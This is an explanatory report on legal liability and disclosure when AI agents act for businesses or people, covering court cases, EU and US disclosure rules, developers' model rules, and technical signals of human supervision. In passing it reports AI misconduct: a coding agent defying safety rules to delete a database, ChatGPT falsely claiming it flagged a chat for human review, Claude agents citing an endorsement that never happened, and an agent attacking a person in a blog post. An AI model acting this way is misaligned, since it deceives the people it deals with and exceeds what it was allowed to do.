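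In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had reasons to doubt this answer, so the court found that he could not reasonably have taken it as fact. Companies may try a similar defence when their own agents are wrong, but it should be weaker because a customer who asks a company about its refund policy has no better source.

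*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants. A July 2024 ruling treated Workday, which supplied the software, as the employer's agent, though Li describes the ruling as treating the AI system as the agent. The ruling only let the case continue. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one visiting Amazon even when software did the clicking. None of the three courts had to decide whether a company must keep a promise that its AI agent made without permission.

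### Relying on a watchman who isn't watching

Two much older cases concern supervision itself. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a train in Cleveland hit a truck at a crossing where the railway's watchman gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart, a passenger in the truck, knew about the watchman and took the lack of a warning to mean that the crossing was safe. A federal appeals court upheld his award. It reasoned that even if no law had required a watchman, the railway had created a practice that travellers relied on, so it had to carry out the practice carefully or warn them that it had stopped. The railway owed this duty only to people who knew about the practice, since someone who had never heard of the watchman could not claim to have relied on him.

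*Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) applied similar reasoning to a lighthouse. A tug ran aground off Louisiana, damaging the cargo on its barge, and the owners blamed the Coast Guard for letting the light go out. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could sue. The Coast Guard had no duty to provide a light, but once it had led sailors to depend on one, it had to take care to keep the light working, to notice if it failed, and to either repair it or warn sailors that it was out.

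These cases would apply best to a principal that used to supervise and then stopped without saying so. Suppose a pharmacy tells customers that a pharmacist reads every message about dosage. After two years it lets an AI agent answer alone, without telling anyone, and a customer takes a harmful dose. She knew of the practice and relied on it, and the pharmacy could have prevented her mistake with a one-sentence notice.

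The comparison is weaker for someone who infers supervision from a human name, as Cursor's customers did with "Sam". Cursor had not told them that a person read each reply, and a court might doubt that a first name establishes a practice. The losses also differ in type. Stewart was injured and the tug's owners suffered damage to cargo, but most losses from AI agents' messages so far are purely financial, and courts are much more reluctant to award damages for such losses in negligence claims.

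Bystanders may fit the old cases better than customers do. Suppose someone in Huntington Park had suffered worse injuries because a witness pressed the police robot's emergency button and waited. The victim could argue that the city had invited people to depend on the button. The city could answer that it had never promised a response, since the button had never reached the police, but a button that never worked seems at least as misleading as a lighthouse that has gone out.

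### A signature as a claim that somebody looked

In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), giving a false cue of supervision was enough to break the law. Christ Clomon owed $9.42 for magazines and received a series of collection letters with the printed signature of a lawyer, Philip Jackson. Jackson had approved the wording of the standard letters, but a computer chose who received which letter, and he had not reviewed Clomon's file or the individual letters before they went out.

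The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the letters violated the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a lawyer sent a message. The signature implied that a lawyer had considered Clomon's case and formed an opinion about it. The court judged the letters by how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand them. Clomon received $1,000 without having to prove any loss.

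In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same court later considered a law firm's letter saying that no lawyer had yet "personally reviewed the particular circumstances of your account". It found that this statement corrected the impression the letterhead gave. The statement was equivalent to disclosing an AI agent's supervision status.

*Clomon* describes the harm of a nominal review well, but its rule comes from a statute about debt collectors and doesn't automatically cover a sales agent that signs its emails "Dan". Lawyers' signatures also have a particular meaning because of their professional duties, and a doctor's signature on an insurance denial is closer to that than "Best wishes, Priya" is. To extend the reasoning to ordinary business messages, a claimant would probably need a general law against deceptive practices, and would have to show that customers take the signature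 to mean that the signer personally reviewed the message.

### What the Raleigh tenant could argue

Laura Mack's landlord evicted her 11 days before a payment date that an email from its office had accepted. The table separates settled rules from the arguments she could base on them.

| Legal route | What is settled | What Mack could argue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | A principal can be bound by a person it made appear authorised | The landlord told residents that its AI agent, Olivia, could handle rent questions | Answering questions about rent may not include changing the due date |
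| UETA | A program can form a contract that no human reviewed | The landlord can't rely on its staff's ignorance of the email | The exchange may not have been a contract |
| Promissory estoppel | A promise can sometimes bind someone if another person reasonably relied on it | She stopped looking for money or another home because she had until 30 November | She must show what she would otherwise have done |
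| Negligent misrepresentation | *Moffatt* held an airline responsible for its chatbot, but does not bind a US court | The office carelessly told her that the date was acceptable | The email was a promise about the future |

Contract law is a problem for Mack because it normally requires each side to give something in exchange. She already owed the money, so her offer to pay it late gave the landlord nothing new. Promissory estoppel exists partly for such cases, and North Carolina's courts have been more willing to accept it as a defence than as a ground for suing, which could help a tenant resisting eviction. But if the landlord already had a court judgment against her by 8 November, the email would not have cancelled it, and she would have to persuade a court to set it aside.

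Most of these arguments work equally well if an employee wrote the email. Apparent authority is easier to apply to an employee, while UETA's rule on electronic agents applies only if software sent the email. The missing AI label could support a separate claim that the landlord deceived her, but it would not by itself make the extension binding. Landymore quotes state senator Jim Burgin drawing the same distinction: "notification is one thing, and I think liability is another".

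### Blaming the agent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has signalled that it will not accept an AI agent's independence as an excuse. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, which quotes this comment, describes his remarks as the administration's clearest statement yet on liability for autonomous agents.

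AI agents do sometimes disobey instructions, although Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. In Brinsa's example, a coding agent broke explicit safety rules when it deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. But it used an access token that allowed the deletion, and no human had to confirm it. PocketOS could truthfully say that its agent had disobeyed, but that would be a poor answer to a car rental business that had lost its bookings, since the business had no say in what the agent could access.

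Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his earlier positions suggest limits. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a provider was not liable merely because others could misuse its product. The FTC cancelled its order in December 2025. On the day of his Rytr dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. If he applies the same distinction to supervision, a company that falsely advertises human review would be at greater legal risk than one whose agent makes a mistake.

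Five days after the Austin event, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over possible dangers to consumers (BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). An FTC case might change how companies behave but not compensate someone in Mack's position, because individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

Private lawsuits therefore matter a great deal, and *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers them to new rules. But experts warn that existing US law may not cover rogue agents. In Senate testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, requires intentional access. Contract law and negligence don't depend on intent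 in the same way, so a tenant suing over a broken promise may have a clearer claim than a company hacked by someone's agent.

### When a principal should be able to back out

If every promise an agent made bound its principal, people would have a reason to trick agents into making bad ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A customer who talks an agent into giving away a games console has not been misled about anything, so there is little reason to make the principal honour the deal.

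Some principals are also badly placed to bear a loss. If Muse's apparent offer to go below Matt Robb's minimum price had bound him, he would have paid for an error that he had tried to prevent and that Meta was better able to fix. Strict liability might also lead businesses to withdraw useful agents or fill every message with disclaimers that few people read.

The ordinary law of mistake already releases some principals from contracts, but it is hard to apply to automated deals. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of a trader, B2C2. Quoine reversed the deals, but in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to. No human had known about the deals as they happened, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, and found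 that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. If two unattended AI agents agree on an absurd price, a court using this test might enforce the deal because neither side's human had noticed.

The main argument against letting principals avoid liability too easily is that they can usually prevent errors more cheaply. Suppose one in 200 of a landlord's messages about payment dates is wrong, and each wrong one costs a tenant $1,000. The expected loss is $5 per message. A staff check costs $2 per message and catches half the errors, saving $2.50 on average. A tenant who phones the office to confirm uses $10 worth of her time, which is more than she could expect to save. Making the landlord bear the loss therefore gives it a financial reason to check, which neither side has if tenants bear the loss.

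A compromise would be to let principals cancel unauthorised promises but make them pay for whatever the third party lost by relying on those promises. Courts sometimes limit damages this way when they enforce a promise because someone relied on it. If an agent sold a $400 bicycle for $40 and the owner cancelled within minutes, the buyer would get nothing. If he had already driven across the city, he would get the cost of the trip but not the bicycle. The same rule could be expensive for a landlord, because a tenant who relied on an extension may have lost her chance to keep her home.

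## What do laws and developers' own rules require an agent to disclose?

Courts decide who bears a loss after someone has relied on a wrong message, but disclosure rules apply earlier, when the recipient can still decide how much to rely on it. How much these rules help someone like the school secretary depends on whether they require the agent to say that it is an AI, and whether they also require it to say if a human is supervising it.

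| Rule | Must the agent say that it is an AI? | Must it say whether a human supervises it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: systems that interact with people | Yes, unless this is obvious | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: published text on matters of public interest | Yes, unless a human reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | No, but a missing label implies review |
| California's AB 3030: clinical messages to patients | Yes, unless a licensed provider read and reviewed the message | No, but a missing notice implies review |
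| California's SB 1001: bots that sell or campaign online | Only where silence would be part of a deliberate deception | No |
| New York City's proposal: automated customer service | It must say that it is not a human | No, but customers should have a way to reach a human |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Yes, if someone sincerely asks | No, but it must not lie about it |

### Agents that contact people in the EU

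The EU's AI Act does not define "agent" (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*), but its Article 50 still covers customer-service and sales agents. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design an AI system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (European Commission, *Article 50*). Providers are the companies that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and then market or use it under their own name.

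The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret that exception as applying only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot doesn't. An agent that phones or emails strangers will therefore nearly always have to disclose that it is an AI.

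Several weak notices also fail to meet the guidelines, including a line in the terms and conditions, the bare word "assistant", and a general statement that a website uses AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. Reminders are likely to be needed in riskier settings, such as health advice or complaints handling, and the system must identify itself whenever someone asks what it is.

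Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's July guidelines now include a paragraph on agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. When such an agent deals with an outsider, it should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

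Article 50 itself mentions only the first of these disclosures. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that an agent need not name its principal.

If the Toronto keyboard sale had taken place in the EU, Meta would have had to make Muse tell the buyer that it was an AI. Under the guidelines, Meta would also have had to make Muse say that it was acting for Matt Robb. Robb would have had no duty to disclose either fact, because that duty falls on the provider. The buyer still wouldn't have learned from these disclosures that Robb didn't know about the appointment.

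An automated shop may have no right to be told that it is dealing with an AI agent. Article 50 protects people, and the guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems that no person is meant to see. A law like this probably wouldn't have required Perplexity's shopping agent to identify itself to Amazon, as Amazon wanted.

These duties are now in force. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August and was not postponed. The amending law delayed only one part of Article 50, the requirement for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them, according to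 the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

### Published text that a human has reviewed

Article 50 also covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce such text must label it as AI-generated, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

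The guidelines require the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count, so the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial would not be enough. The exemption lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

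But that standard doesn't apply to the messages most third parties get from agents, because the guidelines don't count private correspondence as published, even when professional. The guidelines waive the AI notice for messages if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" what the AI wrote and are the main people in the conversation. The guidelines don't specify how thorough a proper review must be.

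They add that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. A property manager who corrects an AI's draft and sends it herself can omit the label, while a landlord whose staff could read the AI's emails but don't must include it.

### When a missing notice implies that a doctor looked

Patients in California have a similar reason to draw conclusions from a missing label. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters must include a notice that AI generated the message and clear instructions for contacting a human. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the notice goes at the top of an email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call.

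Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A patient who knows this and gets a clinical message without a notice can infer that a provider wrote or read it. That inference is wrong if the provider approved the message without reading it.

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 clinical replies a month. The clinic sends 200 automatically, with the notice. Doctors approve the remaining 800, which go out without the notice, but they read only 500 and approve the other 300 without reading them. A patient who trusts the law would be certain that a doctor had read any reply without the notice, but the chance is only five in eight. If the clinic also put the notice on the 300 unread replies, a doctor would have read every reply without it.

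The 300 patients whose doctors approved the AI's replies without properly reviewing them are worse off than the 200 who got an openly automated reply, because they have no warning to be careful and no instructions for reaching a human. A parent wrongly told that a child's dangerous diabetic complication is a stomach bug might have used those instructions. The EU's exemption for published text avoids this problem because readers must still be able to find out who is responsible.

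A clinic breaks the law if it sends replies without the notice and nobody has "read and reviewed" them. It can probably omit the notice legally if a doctor reads the draft, even if the doctor misses an error. A patient who gets a reply without the notice can't tell which of these happened.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a notice on a reply that a doctor had carefully rewritten could make the patient distrust good advice. It also gives clinics that dislike the notice a reason to pay for real review. But it gives them the same reason to pretend to review replies, because a doctor who clicks "approve" in two seconds can remove the notice as easily as one who spends two minutes reading.

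Patients can't easily help enforce the rule, because a patient who doesn't know that an AI drafted her message has little reason to complain. California's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the rule and planned to take complaints through their websites, but Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (December 2024) reported that the starting date was unknown. An inspector could compare how long the clinic's doctors took to approve each message with the message's length, which would at least expose doctors who approved a full page in two seconds.

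AB 3030 also doesn't require the notice on messages about appointments or bills. A patient used to seeing it on clinical emails might infer that a receptionist had checked an appointment email that lacked it.

### Bots that sell, and businesses that won't answer

California's older bot law, SB 1001, took effect in 2019 and is much narrower than its reputation suggests. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

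The law is better suited to companies that deliberately run fake customers than to principals who aren't paying attention, and it would have done little for the Toronto buyer, even in California. Robb didn't intend to deceive anyone, and he didn't know that Muse was writing to the buyer. SB 1001 also defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so an account shared by a person and an agent may not qualify.

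In October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a disclosure rule that doesn't depend on intent. Failing to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The rule would cover any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old phone menus as well as AI agents. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation, according to Sundaram's (2026) *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

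The city mainly wants to stop "doom loops", in which a system keeps sending customers to unhelpful menus or answers. It would presume a business was breaking the rule if it offered no way to reach a person, though the business could try to rebut this (Brinsa, 2026, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*). A single step such as "Press 0" that puts the customer in a queue, with an estimated wait, would be enough. If staff are unavailable or the queue is too long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback within a stated time.

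A way to reach a human would let a customer ask a person to check a particular answer, though it would not show her whether anyone was watching the conversation. This could help customers with money at stake. Brinsa notes that the city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Newer systems may do better, but a refund still depends on a person or system having permission to pay it, and Brinsa points out that a representative who can't reverse a charge is no more useful than the bot.

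The rule would protect customers who contact businesses, but not receptionists who get calls from customers' AI agents. It was still a proposal when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described it on 17 November, two days before the scheduled public hearing.

Sundaram reports that several other states have passed chatbot laws, mostly about disclosing that the chatbot is not human and protecting children, and that few if any of these laws single out customer service. In North Carolina, state senator Jim Burgin's "Bot Bill" on AI disclosure has stalled, so Laura Mack, the Raleigh tenant, can't rely on it.

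### What developers tell their models

A developer can make its models disclose more than the law requires, and can do so in every country at once. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including people who are not its users. The constitution lists not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf as one mark of a good professional. A business may have Claude use another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks.

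A tenant who writes to "Priya" can therefore get a truthful answer by asking, but if she already thinks Priya is a person, she won't ask. The constitution also forbids creating a false impression through technically true statements. Under that rule, Claude arguably shouldn't sign as a named employee in a way designed to make her think a human wrote the message.

The constitution does not require Claude to tell outsiders whether anyone is supervising it. But its ban on deception should stop Claude from claiming that a manager has approved an offer when it has no reason to believe so. Claude often won't know whether anyone is supervising it, since it may see that a message went to an approval queue but not whether anyone read it. If someone asks, an honest reply would then be that it doesn't know.

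OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose 2025 versions set a default rule against misleading the user. A receptionist who answers an agent's call is not the user, so this rule does not protect her. Another rule might, such as a ban on helping with fraud.

Developers' rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. ChatGPT told a user, Allan Brooks, that it had marked his conversation for human review, which it could not do. Claude agents in AI Village told charities about an endorsement that never happened, although this was before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution. A fixed introduction that plays on every call, like the one in Google's Call for Me, is easier to verify than a general instruction to be honest, because anyone who answers the phone can hear whether it played.

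### Objections to requiring more

None of the rules in the table would require anyone to tell the school secretary whether a person had read the email. An obvious reform would be to require agents to disclose whether a human is supervising them. Businesses would probably object first to the cost. In testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce titled *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer-service software, and warned that separate local rules would confuse businesses across the New York area. The testimony addressed a package of City Council bills, not the customer-service rule, but the same complaints could apply to a duty to disclose supervision.

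The burden of disclosure depends on what a business would have to say. It can truthfully claim that staff check every message only if it pays them to do so. If nobody checks the messages, it can say so in one sentence, as the law firm in *Greco* did. Companies that check some messages and not others would have the most work, because they would have to attach the right statement to each one. They might also say as little as possible, for fear that a customer would sue over a mistaken claim of review.

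A second worry is that the notices would become meaningless. In its guidelines, the Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages that they see all the time. Vague wording would be just as bad. Suppose the letting agency whose staff check 30% of its messages adds "A member of our team may review this message" to all of them. A tenant who reads the notice carefully still knows, at most, that there is a 30% chance that someone checked hers. The notice would help her only if its wording differed between checked and unchecked messages.

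Regulators could limit the number of notices by requiring them only for messages where a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo, such as those about a new rent deadline or a change of medicine. This would be difficult because the software would have to detect such messages, even when the promise comes in an ordinary chat, as Muse's did.

Privacy is a stronger objection, and it already applies to the Commission's advice that agents say whom they act for. A woman planning to leave a violent partner might use an agent to ask landlords about flats because she doesn't want to give her name yet. The guidelines don't specify whether the agent could withhold her name until she decided to book a viewing. Someone who phones a landlord can usually ask about the rent without giving a name.

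Whether anyone is supervising an agent can be sensitive information too. If a seller's agent says that nobody is monitoring the conversation, a burglar could infer that the seller is out, and a dishonest buyer could infer that this is a good time to try to trick the agent. In economic games, people took advantage of AI partners more readily than of human ones. An honest seller might therefore be unable to warn honest buyers without exposing himself to dishonest ones.

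This objection is much weaker for a company than for a private person. A landlord can admit that software sends its emails overnight without revealing where anyone is. The company also chose the agent, and can usually afford to have someone check its most important messages. A disclosure duty that applied first to businesses would have covered the emails from Cursor and from Mack's landlord, if an AI wrote them, without requiring Robb to tell strangers that he was out.

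## How could an agent signal its supervision status so that a recipient can rely on it?

Businesses have no common way to tell customers whether a human has read a message, and many agents don't even reliably disclose that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or anyone else, that they are AI. The makers of business agents generally leave disclosure to the companies that use the agents.

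Websites also have little information to rely on. Only 7 of the 30 agents had a published, stable name and set of internet addresses that a site could use to recognise them, and 6 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. These counts come from public documents, not tests of the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have documented. Five agents had a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live, but a business dealing with the agent can't tell whether the user has it on.

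### Email headers

Email has had a label for automatic messages since 2004, when Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, defined a header called Auto-Submitted. Headers are lines of information that travel with an email and that mail programs mostly hide. This one has the value "auto-replied" if software is answering another message, "auto-generated" if software sent the message without being asked, and "no" if a human sent it. An unattended leasing agent that answers a tenant could add:

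```
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied; x-human-approved=no (sent by an AI agent)
```

The first value is standard. Moore reserved parameter names beginning with "x-" for experiments, so a landlord could add "x-human-approved", but other people's mail software may ignore it. The words in brackets are a comment.

The header concerns who submitted a message rather than who wrote it, so it is more relevant to supervision than an AI label. A property manager who corrects an AI's draft and presses "send" has submitted it by hand, so her email should not have the header. But Moore designed the header mainly to stop automatic responders from answering each other forever, and it is less clear what value an agent should give it if its owner approves fifty drafts with one click. A sender can also omit or falsify the header.

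*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), a draft by two Google employees, proposes an email header called "Agent-of" that gives the email address of the human responsible for an agent. The receiving mail system would have to check the header using DKIM, a digital signature that the sender's domain adds to a message. This would stop an agent from naming someone at another organisation as the person responsible, but not from naming the wrong person at the same organisation. The recipient would know whom to complain to, but not whether that person had read the email. Chuang and Gustafsson call the header "simply a claim by the sender". Their draft expires on 21 December 2026 unless renewed.

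MultiMail, a company that provides email for agents, already has a field for supervision. According to its *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends*, MultiMail puts the agent's operator and "oversight mode" in a signed header and adds a visible sentence stating that an AI agent sent the email. A recipient's software can check that MultiMail signed the header. But if the mode only records how the customer set up the agent, an agent whose emails require approval would get the same label whether the customer reads every email or approves them all unread.

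### Signed web requests

A website can get better evidence of who sent a request through Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The agent's provider keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and attaches the signature, its expiry time and the web address. The site fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature. Anyone can copy an agent's user-agent string, but they can't produce this signature without the secret key. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, ChatGPT Agent was the only one they found signing its requests.

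According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working group's September draft (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, and the method doesn't identify human users. The basic signature also doesn't cover the contents of an order form unless the agent adds a digital fingerprint of them. Meunier and Major warn that a site can learn nothing from an unsigned request about its sender, who may be a human.

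An agent can include extra headers in what it signs, so its developer could add one stating that the user had approved an order. The shop would know that the statement came unaltered from the developer, but would still need a reason to believe it. Another draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish a card with an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A card describes the whole agent, so it is a poor place for supervision status, which can change from one action to the next.

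### Payments with and without the customer

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, comes closest to showing a business whether a human approved a particular action. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two cases.

When the customer is present, the shop sends the agent a signed record of the final order. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model. The customer sees the order there and approves it with a signature, which the shop checks before completing the sale.

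Under AP2, a customer who won't be present for a purchase signs a set of limits in advance. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent later finds tickets and signs the order with its own key. The shop checks that the customer signed the limits and that the order falls within them.

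The merchant can therefore tell from the signatures whether the customer approved this order or only the limits. If only the agent signed the order for the $50 car part, the merchant knows that the customer has not approved the final checkout and may never have seen the warning that the part does not fit 2019 models. AP2 lets a merchant who is unsure about an order require the customer to come back and confirm it.

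Even when the customer signs the order herself, the shop can't tell whether she read the warning. In some cases the shop also has to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the customer's own credential. AP2 covers only payments, so it would not have applied to the pickup that Muse arranged in an ordinary chat.

AP2 is also too new to help most shops. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for sign-in standards, announced that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard. In July, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, rated AP2 as in early pilots and found no verified production use by a third party.

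### Identity, authority and supervision

Other proposals would give recipients more information about an agent and its permissions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of an AI, which is roughly one chat session. The ID would be like an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up the plane's maintenance history. It could link to the company running the AI, the AI's safety certificates and any earlier incidents.

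Chan and colleagues argue that a recipient can trust an AI's ID only if nobody altered it in transit, the claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the instance the recipient is dealing with, and the recipient trusts the author. Even then, the information may be wrong. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing its safety. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile when an AI moves money or contacts humans.

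*AICID* (2026), a working prototype, gives IDs to AI systems that contribute to research papers. Each record includes the underlying model and a linked human operator. A journal editor could use the record to find the operator, but would still have to ask whether the operator had read the paper.

Delegation credentials concern what an agent may do, and a recipient could verify them fully without learning whether anyone is paying attention to the agent. According to Shi and DiFranzo's summary, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) treats authority as something a user limits, can audit and can withdraw, so a broad request does not count as permission for everything that follows. Two drafts from August 2026 extend this to chains in which one agent hands work to another. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) separates the questions of which software is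 acting, what authority it has, who passed that authority on, and which human it ultimately acts for. Under *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), authority may only narrow as it passes along the chain, and a recipient checks every link and rejects the whole chain if any link breaks this rule.

An AI agent's identity, authority and supervision are separate facts, and any one can hold without the others. Suppose a tenant gets an email accepting a new rent date. The sender is the letting agency's AI assistant, which might have the authority to extend a deadline by up to two weeks. Its supervision status includes whether a person read the email before it was sent.

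Supervision can matter less when an agent has clear authority to act for its organisation. If Laura Mack's landlord had promised to honour any payment date its AI accepted, she would not have needed to know whether anyone in the office had read the email. But such authority does little for a patient who gets the wrong dose, because she would still be ill even if her clinic accepted full responsibility for its agent's messages.

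### A real person who never sees the message

An agent could also carry proof that its chain of delegation starts with an identified person. In *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, Zagarella (2026) points out that these chains now start with a key or an account, which need not lead to an identified person. His draft defines evidence that such a person, verified as live and present, is at the head of the chain. The draft, updated in August, is an individual proposal with no formal standing.

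Such a credential would help a third party find someone to hold responsible, such as the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. But it would have been misleading about supervision. Readers who saw "verified human" next to the post might have assumed that a person had checked it, although the operator says they had not read it before it appeared.

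A badge that correctly states who is responsible for an agent can still mislead people into thinking someone is watching it. If the badge appears on everything the agent publishes, it can't help anyone tell which posts a person has read.

### Proof that someone approved one action

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes evidence of approval tied to a single action. In the paper's example, an agent asks to release a bank transfer of $2.4 million. Approval software shows the exact transfer to two named approvers, and each has 15 minutes to sign it with a key that the company running the approval system doesn't hold. The bank can check both signatures before it pays, and nobody can reuse them for a different amount or account.

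Schrock, whose company develops the format, acknowledges that a receipt doesn't prove who held the key or that the approver understood the action. Nominal review would therefore still produce valid receipts, as it could have for each of the 121,000 claims that the Cigna doctor denied in two months.

The receipt is still much better than what most records of agent actions contain. Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, lists eleven documents that include a place for a human's authorisation without defining what should go there. He argues that recipients should not accept a bare "a human approved" field as evidence, and should never treat a missing approval as consent.

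| Signal | What a valid one shows | Did a human approve this action? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Submitted header | The sender claims that software sent the message | Probably not |
| Agent-of header | The sender's mail domain vouches for the name of a responsible person | Unknown |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Someone with a key from a known web address signed the request | Unknown |
| AP2, human present | The customer approved this order | Yes, perhaps without reading it |
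| AP2, human not present | The customer approved limits, and the agent chose within them | No |
| Delegation credential | Someone gave the agent a certain permission | Unknown |
| Human-backing credential | An identified person stands behind the agent | Unknown |
| Approval receipt | Someone with an approver's key signed this exact action | Yes, perhaps without reading it |

### Notices that people can read

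Most recipients will never look at a header or a signature, so they need a notice in plain words. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected third party may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. A recipient who has to decide how far to rely on a message would also want to know whether a human approved it, and how soon a human can answer. For an unattended letting agent, the notice could read:

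> An AI assistant for Hillview Lettings wrote and sent this email. Nobody on our staff has read it. The assistant can book repairs and viewings, but it can't change your rent or the date it is due. To reach a person, you can call 555-0142 on weekdays between 9 and 5, or reply with the word PERSON and we will answer within one working day. Reference: 4471.

If Priya had read the email, the first two sentences would change to "An AI assistant drafted this email. Priya Shah checked it against your tenancy record before sending it." Unlike "reviewed by our team", this would show a tenant what Priya had compared the email with.

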